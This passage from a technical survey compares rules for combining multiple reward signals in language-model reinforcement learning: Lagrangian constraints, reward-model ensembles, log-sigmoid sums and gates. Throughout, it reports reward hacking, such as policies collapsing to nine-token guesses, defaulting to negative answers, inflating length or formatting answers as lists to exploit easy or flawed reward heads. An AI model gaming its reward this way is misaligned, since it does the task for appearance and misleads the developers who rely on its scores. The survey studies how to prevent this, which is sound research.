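They proved that, with suitable step sizes, the last policy and its multipliers in a fully optimistic version converge to the constrained optimum, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by a margin, that the rewards are bounded, that the starting model gives every response at least some minimum probability, and that the policy is a list of probabilities that can be adjusted freely. For a policy with a limited set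 of parameters, such as a neural network, they proved only that training ends within some distance of the optimum. That distance depends partly on the minimum probability, which is extremely small for a response of several hundred tokens, so the guarantee may be loose for real language models.

In a toy problem with two possible responses, the starting policy was already optimal, but ordinary updates moved it away and kept it oscillating. Optimistic updates settled on the correct solution. Li, Ju and Shroff then trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The model trained with optimistic updates met the safety constraint and kept competitive rewards, while the one trained with ordinary updates ended up less safe.

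The experiment deliberately used step sizes that would destabilize ordinary training. The multiplier step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and the policy's learning rate was about five times as high. The results show that optimism helps when training is unstable, but they don't show that it would help developers who use smaller steps. The reward and cost models also served as the judges, so the results don't show whether the policy had exploited them.

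### A fixed penalty instead of a moving weight

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* avoids the oscillation by not adjusting the multiplier at all. It subtracts a fixed multiple of the violation from the objective, but only while the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$J_R - \lambda \max(J_C, 0)$$

$J_R$ is the average reward, and $J_C$ is again the excess cost. The paper proves that a suitable $\lambda$ bounds how far the best policy can violate the constraint, without averaging over training steps.

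The difficulty is choosing $\lambda$. In the earlier example, the developers maximize style while keeping average correctness at 0.5 or above. The constraint needed a multiplier of 1.6, or 4.8 once the gamed response's style score had reached 3.0. A fixed penalty has to exceed these values too.

A penalty of 2 would therefore work at first, but after the inflation the best policy would write only the gamed response, and average correctness would fall to 0.2. An adjustable multiplier would keep growing until the policy met the floor again. A fixed penalty is safe only if the developers know how far the easy head's score can rise, and the same is true of an ordinary weighted sum.

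### Constraints under GRPO

Moskovitz et al. and Dai et al. both used PPO and computed a separate advantage for each head. GRPO is now more common, and developers often add the heads together before GRPO standardizes the result. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) found that adding them first interferes with the multipliers, because all the heads then share one standard deviation.

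For example, suppose the main reward and the constrained head are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a group. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and the constrained head has a weight of $\lambda$, the standard deviation of their sum is $\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$. After GRPO divides by it, the effective weights are as follows:

| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Effective weight on the main reward | Effective weight on the constrained head |
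|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Tripling the multiplier raises the constrained head's weight by only a third and cuts the main reward's weight by more than half. With several constraints, raising one multiplier would also weaken the other constraints. Girgis and colleagues tested a constrained version of GRPO on a simulated grid, a driving benchmark and mathematical reasoning. It met the constraints more reliably and matched or improved performance on the main task.

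*Faithful GRPO* (2026), a method for training models that reason about images, standardizes each head separately within the group and then applies the multipliers. This order could also preserve the small weights that GRPO erases. In the earlier group of eight wrong answers, two of them short, GRPO gave each short answer an advantage of 1.73 however small the weight on brevity was. If GRPO standardizes the brevity scores first and then multiplies them by a weight of 0.1, the advantage is 0.17. *Faithful GRPO* rescales the combined advantages once more before the update, so the small weight would survive only if that rescaling is done across many prompts together instead of within each group.

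Separate standardization doesn't enforce a constraint by itself. According to the paper, with fixed multipliers the policy settles on the trade-off the weights imply, even if it misses the thresholds. Adjustable multipliers shift weight toward whichever constraint the policy violates most.

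## Experiments with minimums, averages and log-sigmoid sums

Unlike exact targets, averages and minimums don't require developers to keep measuring the true goal. Much of the evidence about them comes from *ensembles*, groups of reward models that all score the same quality.

### Five copies of one reward model

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score. They compared three ways of turning the scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ into one reward: the mean $\bar r$, the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization, and a mean with a penalty for disagreement, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization:

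$$R = \bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

Suppose four copies score a bad response at about 1, but a flaw in the fifth leads it to score the same response at 3. All five score a decent response at 1.2.

| Rule | Bad response (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 3.0) | Decent response (1.2 from each) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Mean with penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.08 | 1.20 |
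| Minimum | 0.90 | 1.20 |

Only the mean selects the bad response. The penalty still allows a little exploitation, though. If all five copies start at the same score and the policy raises one of them by $x$, the reward changes by $0.2x - 0.08x^2$. This is a net gain when $x$ is below 2.5 points and a net loss when it is above. Under the minimum, raising one copy in the same case doesn't change the reward.

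The experiments used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, which another project had trained on human preferences, labeled the comparisons and served as the held-out evaluator. In some runs, Coste and colleagues mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

The first experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles raised the evaluator's final score over the average single model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, sampling eventually overoptimized the mean, but not the minimum or the penalized mean.

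PPO was a harder test for the ensembles. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalized mean reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to do the same and ended with a much lower score.

Measurements of disagreement suggest that the penalty worked by discouraging responses that only some copies overrated. With noisy labels, the variance among the copies grew about 2.5-fold during PPO training on the mean, but only by about 20% under the penalized mean. Ensembles of four copies did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth copy added little.

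### Mistakes that every copy makes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained their reward models on human-labeled data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They examined whether reward models built on the same pretrained model are too alike. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

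The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data, but they often differed on which new response scored highest. When two of the largest models scored the same 16 summaries, they ranked the same one first 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% of the time if they didn't.

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also gave better results. The largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger T5 model compared each pick with a summary from the starting policy. It preferred the pick 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of five models with the same pretraining, and 90.0% with the mean of five with different pretraining. The minimum did slightly worse than the mean, at 86.8% with the same pretraining and 88.3% with different pretraining. It beat the mean only with the smallest reward models, and Eisenstein and colleagues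 judged it inferior overall.

Reinforcement learning exposed the limits of ensembles. The next table gives the evaluator's average score for summaries after training with each of two KL coefficients. The smaller coefficient lets the policy move farther from its starting point. The ensembles averaged their reward models' scores.

| Reward in training | 220M-parameter models, KL 0.03 | 220M, KL 0.01 | 770M, KL 0.03 | 770M, KL 0.01 |
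|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.46 | −1.78 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Five, same pretraining | −0.46 | −1.31 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Five, different pretraining | −0.34 | −0.82 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

With the smallest reward models, the score fell for every method, though least for the ensemble whose members had different pretraining. With 770-million-parameter models, only that ensemble's score kept rising. These scores may overstate how well all the methods worked, because the evaluator was trained on the same data as the reward models. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, detected more reward hacking.

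Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific exploits that no ensemble prevented. In the helpfulness task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the comparison data had that format. Policies trained on summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained on factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error.

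All five reward models gave these tricks high scores, so combining the scores didn't help. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can capture uncertainty about borderline cases but tend to underestimate it for outputs far from their training data. As training moves the policy toward such outputs, the reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### How much an average can remove

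Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a result that accounts for both the gains and the limits of averaging. If we draw $n$ reward models at random from all those a training procedure could produce, their average score approaches $\bar r$, the mean score over all possible models, as $n$ grows. The true reward of the best policy for the averaged score then approaches that of the best policy for $\bar r$. The difference shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many models roughly halves it.

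If $\bar r$ equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble recovers the ideal policy. But if the training procedure produces models that overrate lists by two points on average, $\bar r$ does too, and averaging more models doesn't remove the error. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, independent training runs and perfect optimization under a KL penalty. It covers the mean but not the minimum, and the paper reports no experiments on ensembles.

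Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the same limit with a standard formula. If each of $J$ models has an error variance of $v$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$v\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60% of its original value, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%. In one test with real models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

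Choosing from more candidates also reduces the benefit of averaging. Under suitable assumptions about the errors, the chosen response's score exceeds its real quality by at most about $\sqrt{2V \log K}$, where $V$ is the variance of the averaged error and $K$ is the number of candidates. (This leaves out any error that is the same for all responses to a prompt, since it doesn't affect the choice.) For a single model with an error variance of 1 and 64 candidates, the bound is 2.9 points. The five correlated models lower it only to 2.2.

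Afrin and Shihab also proved that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every model wrongly adds two points to a response, the scores are identical to those of a response that deserves two more points. The mean and the minimum both rise by two, and the disagreement penalty stays the same. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a human judgment or a correct answer.

A small test compared the rules on 120 grade-school mathematics problems. A weak language model that was right only 3% of the time wrote 32 candidate answers to each problem, and five reward models scored them. The minimum and the penalized mean each chose a correct answer on 13 problems, the plain mean on 12, and the best single model on 9. These differences are too small to show that any rule is better than the mean.

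Changing the reward models may help more than changing how to combine them. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a reward model with several internal sub-networks and merged them into one network of ordinary size. Using the same KL coefficient as Coste and colleagues, they trained small policies with PPO on the merged model and on ensembles of four reward models. The policies were scored by a larger reward model. The best versions of the merged model generally produced higher-scoring policies than the ensembles did under the mean, the minimum or the penalized mean, but the scores of policies trained on merged models still declined after peaking.

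### Why copies are a poor guide to different qualities

These results don't carry over directly to heads that measure different things, because a correctness head and a style head may both be right when they disagree. If copies of one head disagree, at least one must be wrong, so a low score is a useful warning.

The disagreement penalty shows the problem most clearly, because it can select a less correct response whose style is no better. With $\lambda = 1$, a response that scores 3.0 on correctness and 0.6 on style gets 0.36, while one that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.60. A lone score of 3.0 would be suspicious among copies, but on a correctness head it may just mean that the answer is excellent. The penalty does give the desired result in the running example, where the sound response scores 0.7 on correctness and 0.6 on style and the gamed one scores 0.2 and 1.4. Their penalized scores are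 0.65 and 0.44.

The minimum never penalizes a response for improving on one head, but it depends on the zero point of each Bradley–Terry score, which is arbitrary and can even differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum and the median meaningless even for copies, so they added a training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. This gives copies a reasonable common reference point, but when the heads score different qualities, it doesn't establish that a zero on correctness is as good as a zero on style.

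Averaging also changes its meaning. Across copies, it removes independent errors, but across qualities, it is a weighted sum. *RVPO* (2026) points out that even after developers standardize each head, a high score on one can still make up for a low score on another. It proposes a soft minimum across the different heads. A common form is

$$R = -\frac{1}{k}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k r_i}\right)$$

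This is nearly the mean when $k$ is close to zero, and it approaches the minimum as $k$ grows. For small $k$, it is approximately the mean minus $k/2$ times the variance, so it resembles the disagreement penalty. Unlike that penalty, it never falls when a head's score rises. In the running example, the gamed response wins 0.71 to 0.65 at $k = 0.5$, and the sound response wins 0.65 to 0.63 at $k = 1$. At $k = 2$, the gamed response can't win at any style score, because its reward stays below 0.55.

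One advantage of using different heads is that they are less likely than copies of one head to be vulnerable to the same tricks. For example, a trick that raises a style score may not affect the result of a program that checks answers. Learned heads are less independent than that, since a confident tone could raise the scores for both correctness and helpfulness. No rule based only on the scores could then detect the problem.

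### Turning addition into "and"

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) presents a rule for combining rewards that measure different qualities. It starts from the goal that a response should be good on every quality, and derives the reward that would produce such responses.

Their derivation uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. Suppose the developers instead want to multiply it by the probability that the response is good, raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, Bayes' rule says that this gives exactly the starting model's distribution of good responses. The two expressions match if

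$$R = \log P(\text{good})$$

Wang and colleagues choose a reference response for each prompt and call another response "good" if a person would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a response is good is $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ and $r^{\text{ref}}$ are the scores of the response and the reference, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary constant in the scores.

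With several heads, the developers need the probability that a response is good on all of them, but each head gives only its own probability. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgment on each quality is independent of the judgments on the others. The probabilities then multiply, and their logarithms add:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

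The assumption is that, for any given response, knowing that a person found it helpful doesn't change the chance that they also find it harmless. Helpful responses can still be less harmless than unhelpful ones.

If the reference in the running example scores 0.5 on both heads, the result depends on the scale of the scores. The table shows the result on the original scale and with all scores, including the reference's, multiplied by four.

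| Scale | Response | P(good on correctness) | P(good on style) | P(good on both) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.29 | −1.24 |
| 1 | Gamed | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| 4 | Sound | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.88 |
| 4 | Gamed | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.23 | −1.49 |

At scale 1, the gamed response narrowly wins because the sound response's 0.5-point lead on correctness implies that people would prefer it on that quality only 62% of the time, too weak a preference to outweigh the difference in style. At scale 4, the same lead implies 88%, and the sound response wins easily. A reward model whose predicted preferences on correctness are too close to 50% therefore weakens the protection, even if it ranks every response correctly.

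The rule also limits how much an inflated score can raise the reward. The logarithm of a probability can't exceed zero, so at scale 4 the gamed response's reward can't rise above −1.46, however high its style score. At scales above about 2.2, this ceiling is below the sound response's reward, so the gamed response can't win. At scale 1, the ceiling is −0.85, which is higher than the sound response's reward.

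A small change in one head's score changes the reward in proportion to the probability that the response is *not* good on that head. A small gain in correctness therefore raises the gamed response's reward 29 times as much as an equal gain in style at scale 4, but only twice as much at scale 1.

This result also depends on assuming that the judgments are independent. If they instead overlap as much as possible, everyone who approves of the quality with the lower probability also approves of the other, so the probability of being good on both is the smaller of the two probabilities. At scale 1, that is 0.52 for the sound response and 0.43 for the gamed one, so the sound response wins. The same reasoning therefore leads to the minimum rule, applied to probabilities, when positive dependence is as strong as possible.

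### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues trained two 220-million-parameter reward models on Bai and colleagues' human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a small version of PaLM 2 with PPO, using several strengths of KL penalty. They also ran best-of-$k$ sampling with up to 191 responses, which separates the effect of the reward from any difficulty in training the policy.

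The baseline was a weighted sum of the original scores. The paper tested nine weights on helpfulness, from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported the best result in the final evaluation, which made the comparison harder for its own method. The best weights were 0.5 for sampling and 0.6 for PPO.

The log-sigmoid sum has no weights, but its reference scores also affect how much each reward head counts. A low reference is easy to beat, and once responses score well above it, raising that head's score further adds little to the sum, so training focuses on the other head. For sampling, Wang and colleagues set both references at the median score of the starting model's responses to the prompt. For PPO, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because the best weighted sum had also favored helpfulness.

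A larger T5 reward model scored the results. A response counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the best weighted sum with both PPO and sampling. It was already ahead when the policy had barely moved from its starting point, where there is little reward hacking, so Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to the "and" effect. After more training, the weighted sum's results got worse and the gap widened. Policies trained on the log-sigmoid sum also tended to have similar scores on the two heads, while the weighted sum often produced a high score on one and a low score on the other.

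This is good evidence against a plain weighted sum of these two heads. However, the T5 evaluator used as the judge learned from the same comparison data as the reward models, and Eisenstein and colleagues had found that such evaluators can miss reward hacking. The win condition also required success on both heads, which is what the log-sigmoid sum is designed to achieve. Developers who would accept a small loss of harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness might rank the policies differently.

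In experiments with one head at a time, Wang and colleagues also used a larger PaLM 2 model to compare responses. The transformed reward did better according to both judges at every distance from the starting policy. It also made two known shortcuts less common. Policies trained for helpfulness wrote fewer lists, and those trained for harmlessness less often told users to consult a professional such as a therapist or lawyer.

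The log-sigmoid helps on a single head because it reduces the credit for scores that are already high. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on the original scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, so the larger change would mostly amplify noise.

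An ablation on the helpfulness task tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, as the theory predicts, because adding a constant to every response's score for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference, which in effect uses an arbitrary zero as the reference for every prompt, made results worse than the baseline. If that zero is too low, the reward levels off while the responses are still poor. If it is too high, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line, and the transformation has no effect.

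The same straight-line behavior could matter when the primary head is hard to score well on. If all of a policy's responses score far below the reference on correctness, correctness counts much as it would in an ordinary sum. Gains on the easy head still raise the combined reward until the easy head's contribution levels off.

### Later tests with learned heads

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested a related transformation on the same two qualities. They borrowed it from economics, where an extra loaf of bread is worth more to a hungry person than to a well-fed one. They applied it only to the harmlessness score $r$:

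$$T(r) = \begin{cases} \log(r+1) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ 2r & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

For example, a response that scores 6 on helpfulness and −3 on harmlessness has a plain sum of 3, which is higher than the sum of 2 for a response that scores 1 on each. After the transformation, the totals are 0 and 1.69, so the more harmless response ranks higher.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, and compared the result with a policy trained on the plain sum. A 27-billion-parameter judge model rated the new policy more harmless in 75% of the comparisons that had a winner. The figure was 61% when each tie counted as half a win, so more than half of the comparisons must have been ties. The policies were nearly equal on helpfulness, where the new one scored 52%.

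Most of the benefit seems to have come from the doubled penalty on low scores. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the doubling, helpfulness fell sharply because the policy began to evade questions. When they removed the logarithm instead, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence for reducing the credit on high scores, which is the part most relevant when a policy inflates the score from the easiest head. The baseline also used equal weights, so a weighted sum with more weight on harmlessness might have narrowed the gap.

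Multiplying scores is another way to require success on every head, since adding logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. To train models that reason about images, *SAIL-RL* (2025) multiplied scores for the decision whether to reason at length, the quality of the reasoning, and the final answer. Under an average, a correct answer could make up for poor reasoning. Replacing the average with a product raised scores by 3.3 points on MathVision, 3.1 on LogicVista and 2.3 on MMMU, three benchmarks of questions about images. The paper also found that yes-or-no scores from the judge model worked better than continuous scores, because current models struggle to give consistent fine-grained ones.

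The most direct later test of the log-sigmoid is less favorable. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on one learned reward model and compared several transformations of its score. For the log-sigmoid, they used the 85th percentile of reference scores, as Wang and colleagues had done for helpfulness. With the log-sigmoid, the policy's win rate still fell during training while the reward model's score rose.

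After each policy had trained for one pass through the data, a separate language model compared its answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions. The win rates below are corrected for answer length, and 50% means no improvement.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Average of several reward models' parameters (WARM) | 60.7% |
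| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid prevented the collapse that the original score caused, but the resulting policy was no better than the starting model. The most successful transformation was the plain sigmoid of the score minus a reference score, which stays between 0 and 1, while the log-sigmoid has no lower limit. Fu and colleagues argue that bounded rewards stabilize training because very large rewards make it hard for PPO's extra network to estimate the expected reward. The plain sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which has no such network.

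That result concerns a single head, but the plain sigmoid loses the "and" property when developers add several heads together. A response with a 100% chance of being good on style and a 0% chance on correctness would score 1.0, the same as a response with a 50% chance on each. The log-sigmoid sum would score the second response far higher, because the first has no chance of being good on both.

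## Direct comparisons of the rules on language models

The experiments so far mostly compared one new rule with a weighted sum or a single reward model. Li and colleagues trained the same models on the same data under many different rules, so their results show more directly how much the choice of rule matters.

Every run combined a correctness head with a deliberately added easy head, and each head gave 0 or 1. In mathematics, the easy head rewarded either a response under 200 tokens or a negative final answer. Developers might want brevity, but the negative-answer head imitates a grader flaw, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. Training lasted 500 steps on hard problems, with responses limited to 512 tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B with the brevity head on 1,498 held-out problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems that at least one of four sampled answers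 solves.

| Training signal | Pass@4 | Mean length in tokens | Share of answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 |
| Gate on correctness | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

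Every combination in the table except the gate ended with nine-token answers. Under the equal sum, the policy solved 20.7% of the problems with one attempt and 22.0% with four, so it must have made nearly the same guess each time.

These guesses still beat the starting model, but mainly because of the 512-token limit. The starting model's responses averaged 497 tokens, so the limit probably cut many of them off before the answer. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got 5% of the problems right under the same limit before training and 68% under an 8,192-token limit. The run on correctness alone is therefore a better reference point than the starting model.

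Compared with that reference, the gate shortened responses by 44% and lowered pass@4 by about five points. Short wrong answers still made up 37% of the policy's output, but the gate gave them no credit. The weight on brevity inside the gate made little difference. When Li and colleagues varied it sixteenfold on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, single-answer accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% for correctness alone and 12% for the equal sum.

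### Why the minimum and the small weight fail

A rule can fail because it gives guessing the highest reward, or because training never finds the policy that the rule would reward most. The published rates make it possible to tell these cases apart. The next table gives the average reward that three of the trained Qwen3-4B policies would each earn on the held-out problems under four rules.

| Rule | Policy trained on correctness alone | Nine-token guesses | Policy trained with the gate |
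|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two heads | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Minimum | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Gate | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Under the equal sum, guessing earns the highest reward of the three options, so the failure comes from the rule itself. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, guessing earns much less than either alternative, yet the policy still ended up guessing. This is consistent with GRPO cancelling the effect of a small weight in any group without a correct answer.

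The minimum rewards only answers that are both correct and short, and the gated policy produces more of those than the guessing policy does. Training on the minimum therefore stopped well short of the best available reward. The starting model wrote a correct short answer only 0.3% of the time. To do better, a policy could learn to reason in under 200 tokens or to guess, and guessing is much easier to learn. A correct 300-token solution earns nothing under the minimum, so training doesn't reinforce solving problems, which the policy would need to learn before it could shorten its reasoning. Under the gate, that solution earns half the full reward, so the policy can learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later.

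With the negative-answer head, the minimum gives a reward only when the right answer is negative, as it is in about one problem in twenty. On the other problems every answer earns 0, so nothing discourages a habit of answering with a negative number. Qwen3-1.7B didn't develop the habit, but its pass@4 stalled at 0.387, compared with 0.481 when the reward was correctness alone. Qwen3-4B gave negative answers 76% of the time, and its pass@4 fell to 0.051.

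Li and colleagues also tried a rule, adapted from work on image generation, that penalizes each response for its distance from the Pareto front of its group. It reached a pass@4 of 0.203 with the brevity head. Under this rule, a short guess lies on the front alongside a long correct solution and gets the same reward, unless some answer in the group is both correct and short.

### Why the same weights hold in one setting and collapse in another

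The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 protected correctness in only one of the four mathematics settings.

| Model and easy head | Pass@4 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Pass@4 with correctness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | 0.202 | 0.481 |
| Qwen3-4B, brevity | 0.213 | 0.634 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answer | 0.040 | 0.481 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answer | 0.616 | 0.634 |

The small weight has its intended effect only in groups that contain a correct answer. After training on correctness alone, Qwen3-1.7B failed all four attempts on 52% of the problems, compared with 37% for Qwen3-4B. The larger model therefore probably had more groups in which the weight worked. Greater starting skill can't explain this, because the larger model initially solved fewer problems than the smaller one. It may have learned to answer correctly before negative answers became common.

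How often the easy behavior appears also matters, since training can't reinforce an answer that the policy never samples. Training Qwen3-4B on correctness alone raised the share of short answers from 1% to 20%, because shorter solutions fit within the response limit. The share of negative answers reached only 4%, close to the share of problems whose correct answer is negative. There were therefore many more opportunities for the brevity head to reinforce a wrong answer.

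The successful run might also have failed later. On Qwen3-1.7B with the negative-answer head, Li and colleagues tried weights on the easy head from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2% to 3%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on an equal sum with the negative-answer head, matched the correctness-only run for most of training before falling to 4% accuracy, compared with 71% for the gate.

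### KL penalties and a third reward

Li and colleagues tried adding a KL penalty to the equal sum at two strengths, and neither helped. On Qwen3-4B with the brevity head, a coefficient of 0.01 gave a single-answer accuracy of 20.3%, about the same as no penalty. A coefficient of 1 gave 5.4%, barely above the starting model's 4.9%, because the policy hardly changed. The two coefficients differ by a factor of 100, so a value between them might still help.

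The equal sum did worse with three rewards, for correctness, brevity and negative answers. A short, wrong, negative answer satisfied two heads, while a long correct answer to a typical problem satisfied one. The policies first became brief and then began to give negative answers. By the end of training, 100% of both Qwen models' answers were short and negative, and accuracy was below 2%. Rubric dropout, which randomly drops the easy heads from half the groups, gave the same result. The gate kept 82% of the correctness-only accuracy on the smaller model and 90% on the larger one, and negative answers stayed near 4%.

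### Programs and other models

In the programming experiments, Li and colleagues gave each problem a large test input on which a human-written solution needed at least 10 milliseconds. One easy head rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, which correct programs could do. Another rewarded programs that ran in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. The table shows pass@4 for Qwen3-4B on 185 held-out problems.

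| Training signal | Limit of 60 ms | Limit of 3 ms |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness alone | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Equal sum | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| Gate | 0.595 | 0.585 |

With the 60-millisecond limit, the gated policy also wrote faster programs than the correctness-only policy, averaging 434 milliseconds instead of 486. The equal sum lowered the average to 63 milliseconds, mostly by producing fast but incorrect programs. But the sum and the gate produced nearly equal shares of programs that were both correct and faster than the human solution, at 20.1% and 21.5%. The sum mainly hurt performance on problems that the policy could have solved with slower programs.

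The results on Llama models depended more on which easy head was used. With the negative-answer head, the equal sum reduced Llama-3.1-8B's pass@4 from 0.873 to 0.075, while the gate raised it to 0.936. With a brevity head that rewarded responses under 128 tokens, the same model didn't collapse under the equal sum or the minimum. It learned to reason briefly, and its single-answer accuracy stayed between 55% and 62%. The Lagrangian version stayed above 60%, close to the gate's 63%. All of these accuracies were well below the 77% achieved with the correctness reward alone.

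The Llama models trained on problems chosen to suit their ability, and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 55% of them before training. Many of its groups would therefore have contained correct answers, which fits the theory that skill protects the primary head. When the smaller Llama-3.2-3B trained on the hard problems, which it rarely solved, the equal sum again produced answers of about eight tokens. Accuracy was 17%, compared with 20% for correctness alone and 18% for the gate, so a policy can stop reasoning on problems this hard with little change in its accuracy.

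### What the Lagrangian run tested

Li and colleagues describe their Lagrangian baseline as an adaptation of the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, but it constrains something quite different. It trains on $R_P + \nu R_A$, where $R_P$ is correctness, $R_A$ is the easy reward and $\nu$ is the multiplier. After each batch, the multiplier changes as follows:

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \nu + 0.05\,(0.5 - \bar R_A)\}$$

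Here $\bar R_A$ is the share of responses that earn the easy reward. The rule requires at least half the responses to earn it by being short or, in the other setting, negative. At the start, when about 1% of responses are short, the multiplier grows from 0.5 by about 0.025 per batch, which pushes the policy harder toward short responses.

Once nearly every response is short, the multiplier falls at the same rate, taking about twenty batches to go from 0.5 to zero. Training then continues on correctness alone, but Qwen3-4B still ended with nine-token guesses. By the time the multiplier reached zero, the policy had probably stopped sampling worked solutions, so the correctness head had only guesses to score. Removing the easy reward after a collapse may therefore be too late to undo it.

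The constraint was even less suitable for negative answers. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so any policy that met the floor by giving negative answers half the time would get at least 45% of the problems wrong. This doesn't explain why accuracy fell as low as 3.5%.

The original method held every head at a target, kept the policy close to the starting model, and could give a head a negative weight once its score passed the target. In this version the multiplier can't fall below zero, so the rule never discourages excess brevity, and the run had no KL penalty. The results show that a floor under the easy head can fail badly. Li and colleagues didn't test a ceiling on the easy head or a floor under correctness, so the results don't show that either would fail. A floor under correctness would still have a problem with GRPO, because a group with no correct answer gives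 the correctness head nothing to reinforce, whatever its multiplier.

The findings are also limited because all of these heads are written rules. The experiments isolate the effect of the combination rule, but they can't show how a gate behaves when a policy fools the reward model that opens it.

### Standardizing each head separately

Several methods keep all the heads and try to balance their influence during training, commonly by standardizing each head's scores within the group before adding them. *Decomposer* (2026), which does this to train models that turn music into programs, explains that under an ordinary sum, heads whose scores vary widely can dominate the advantage even if the developers meant the others to influence it too.

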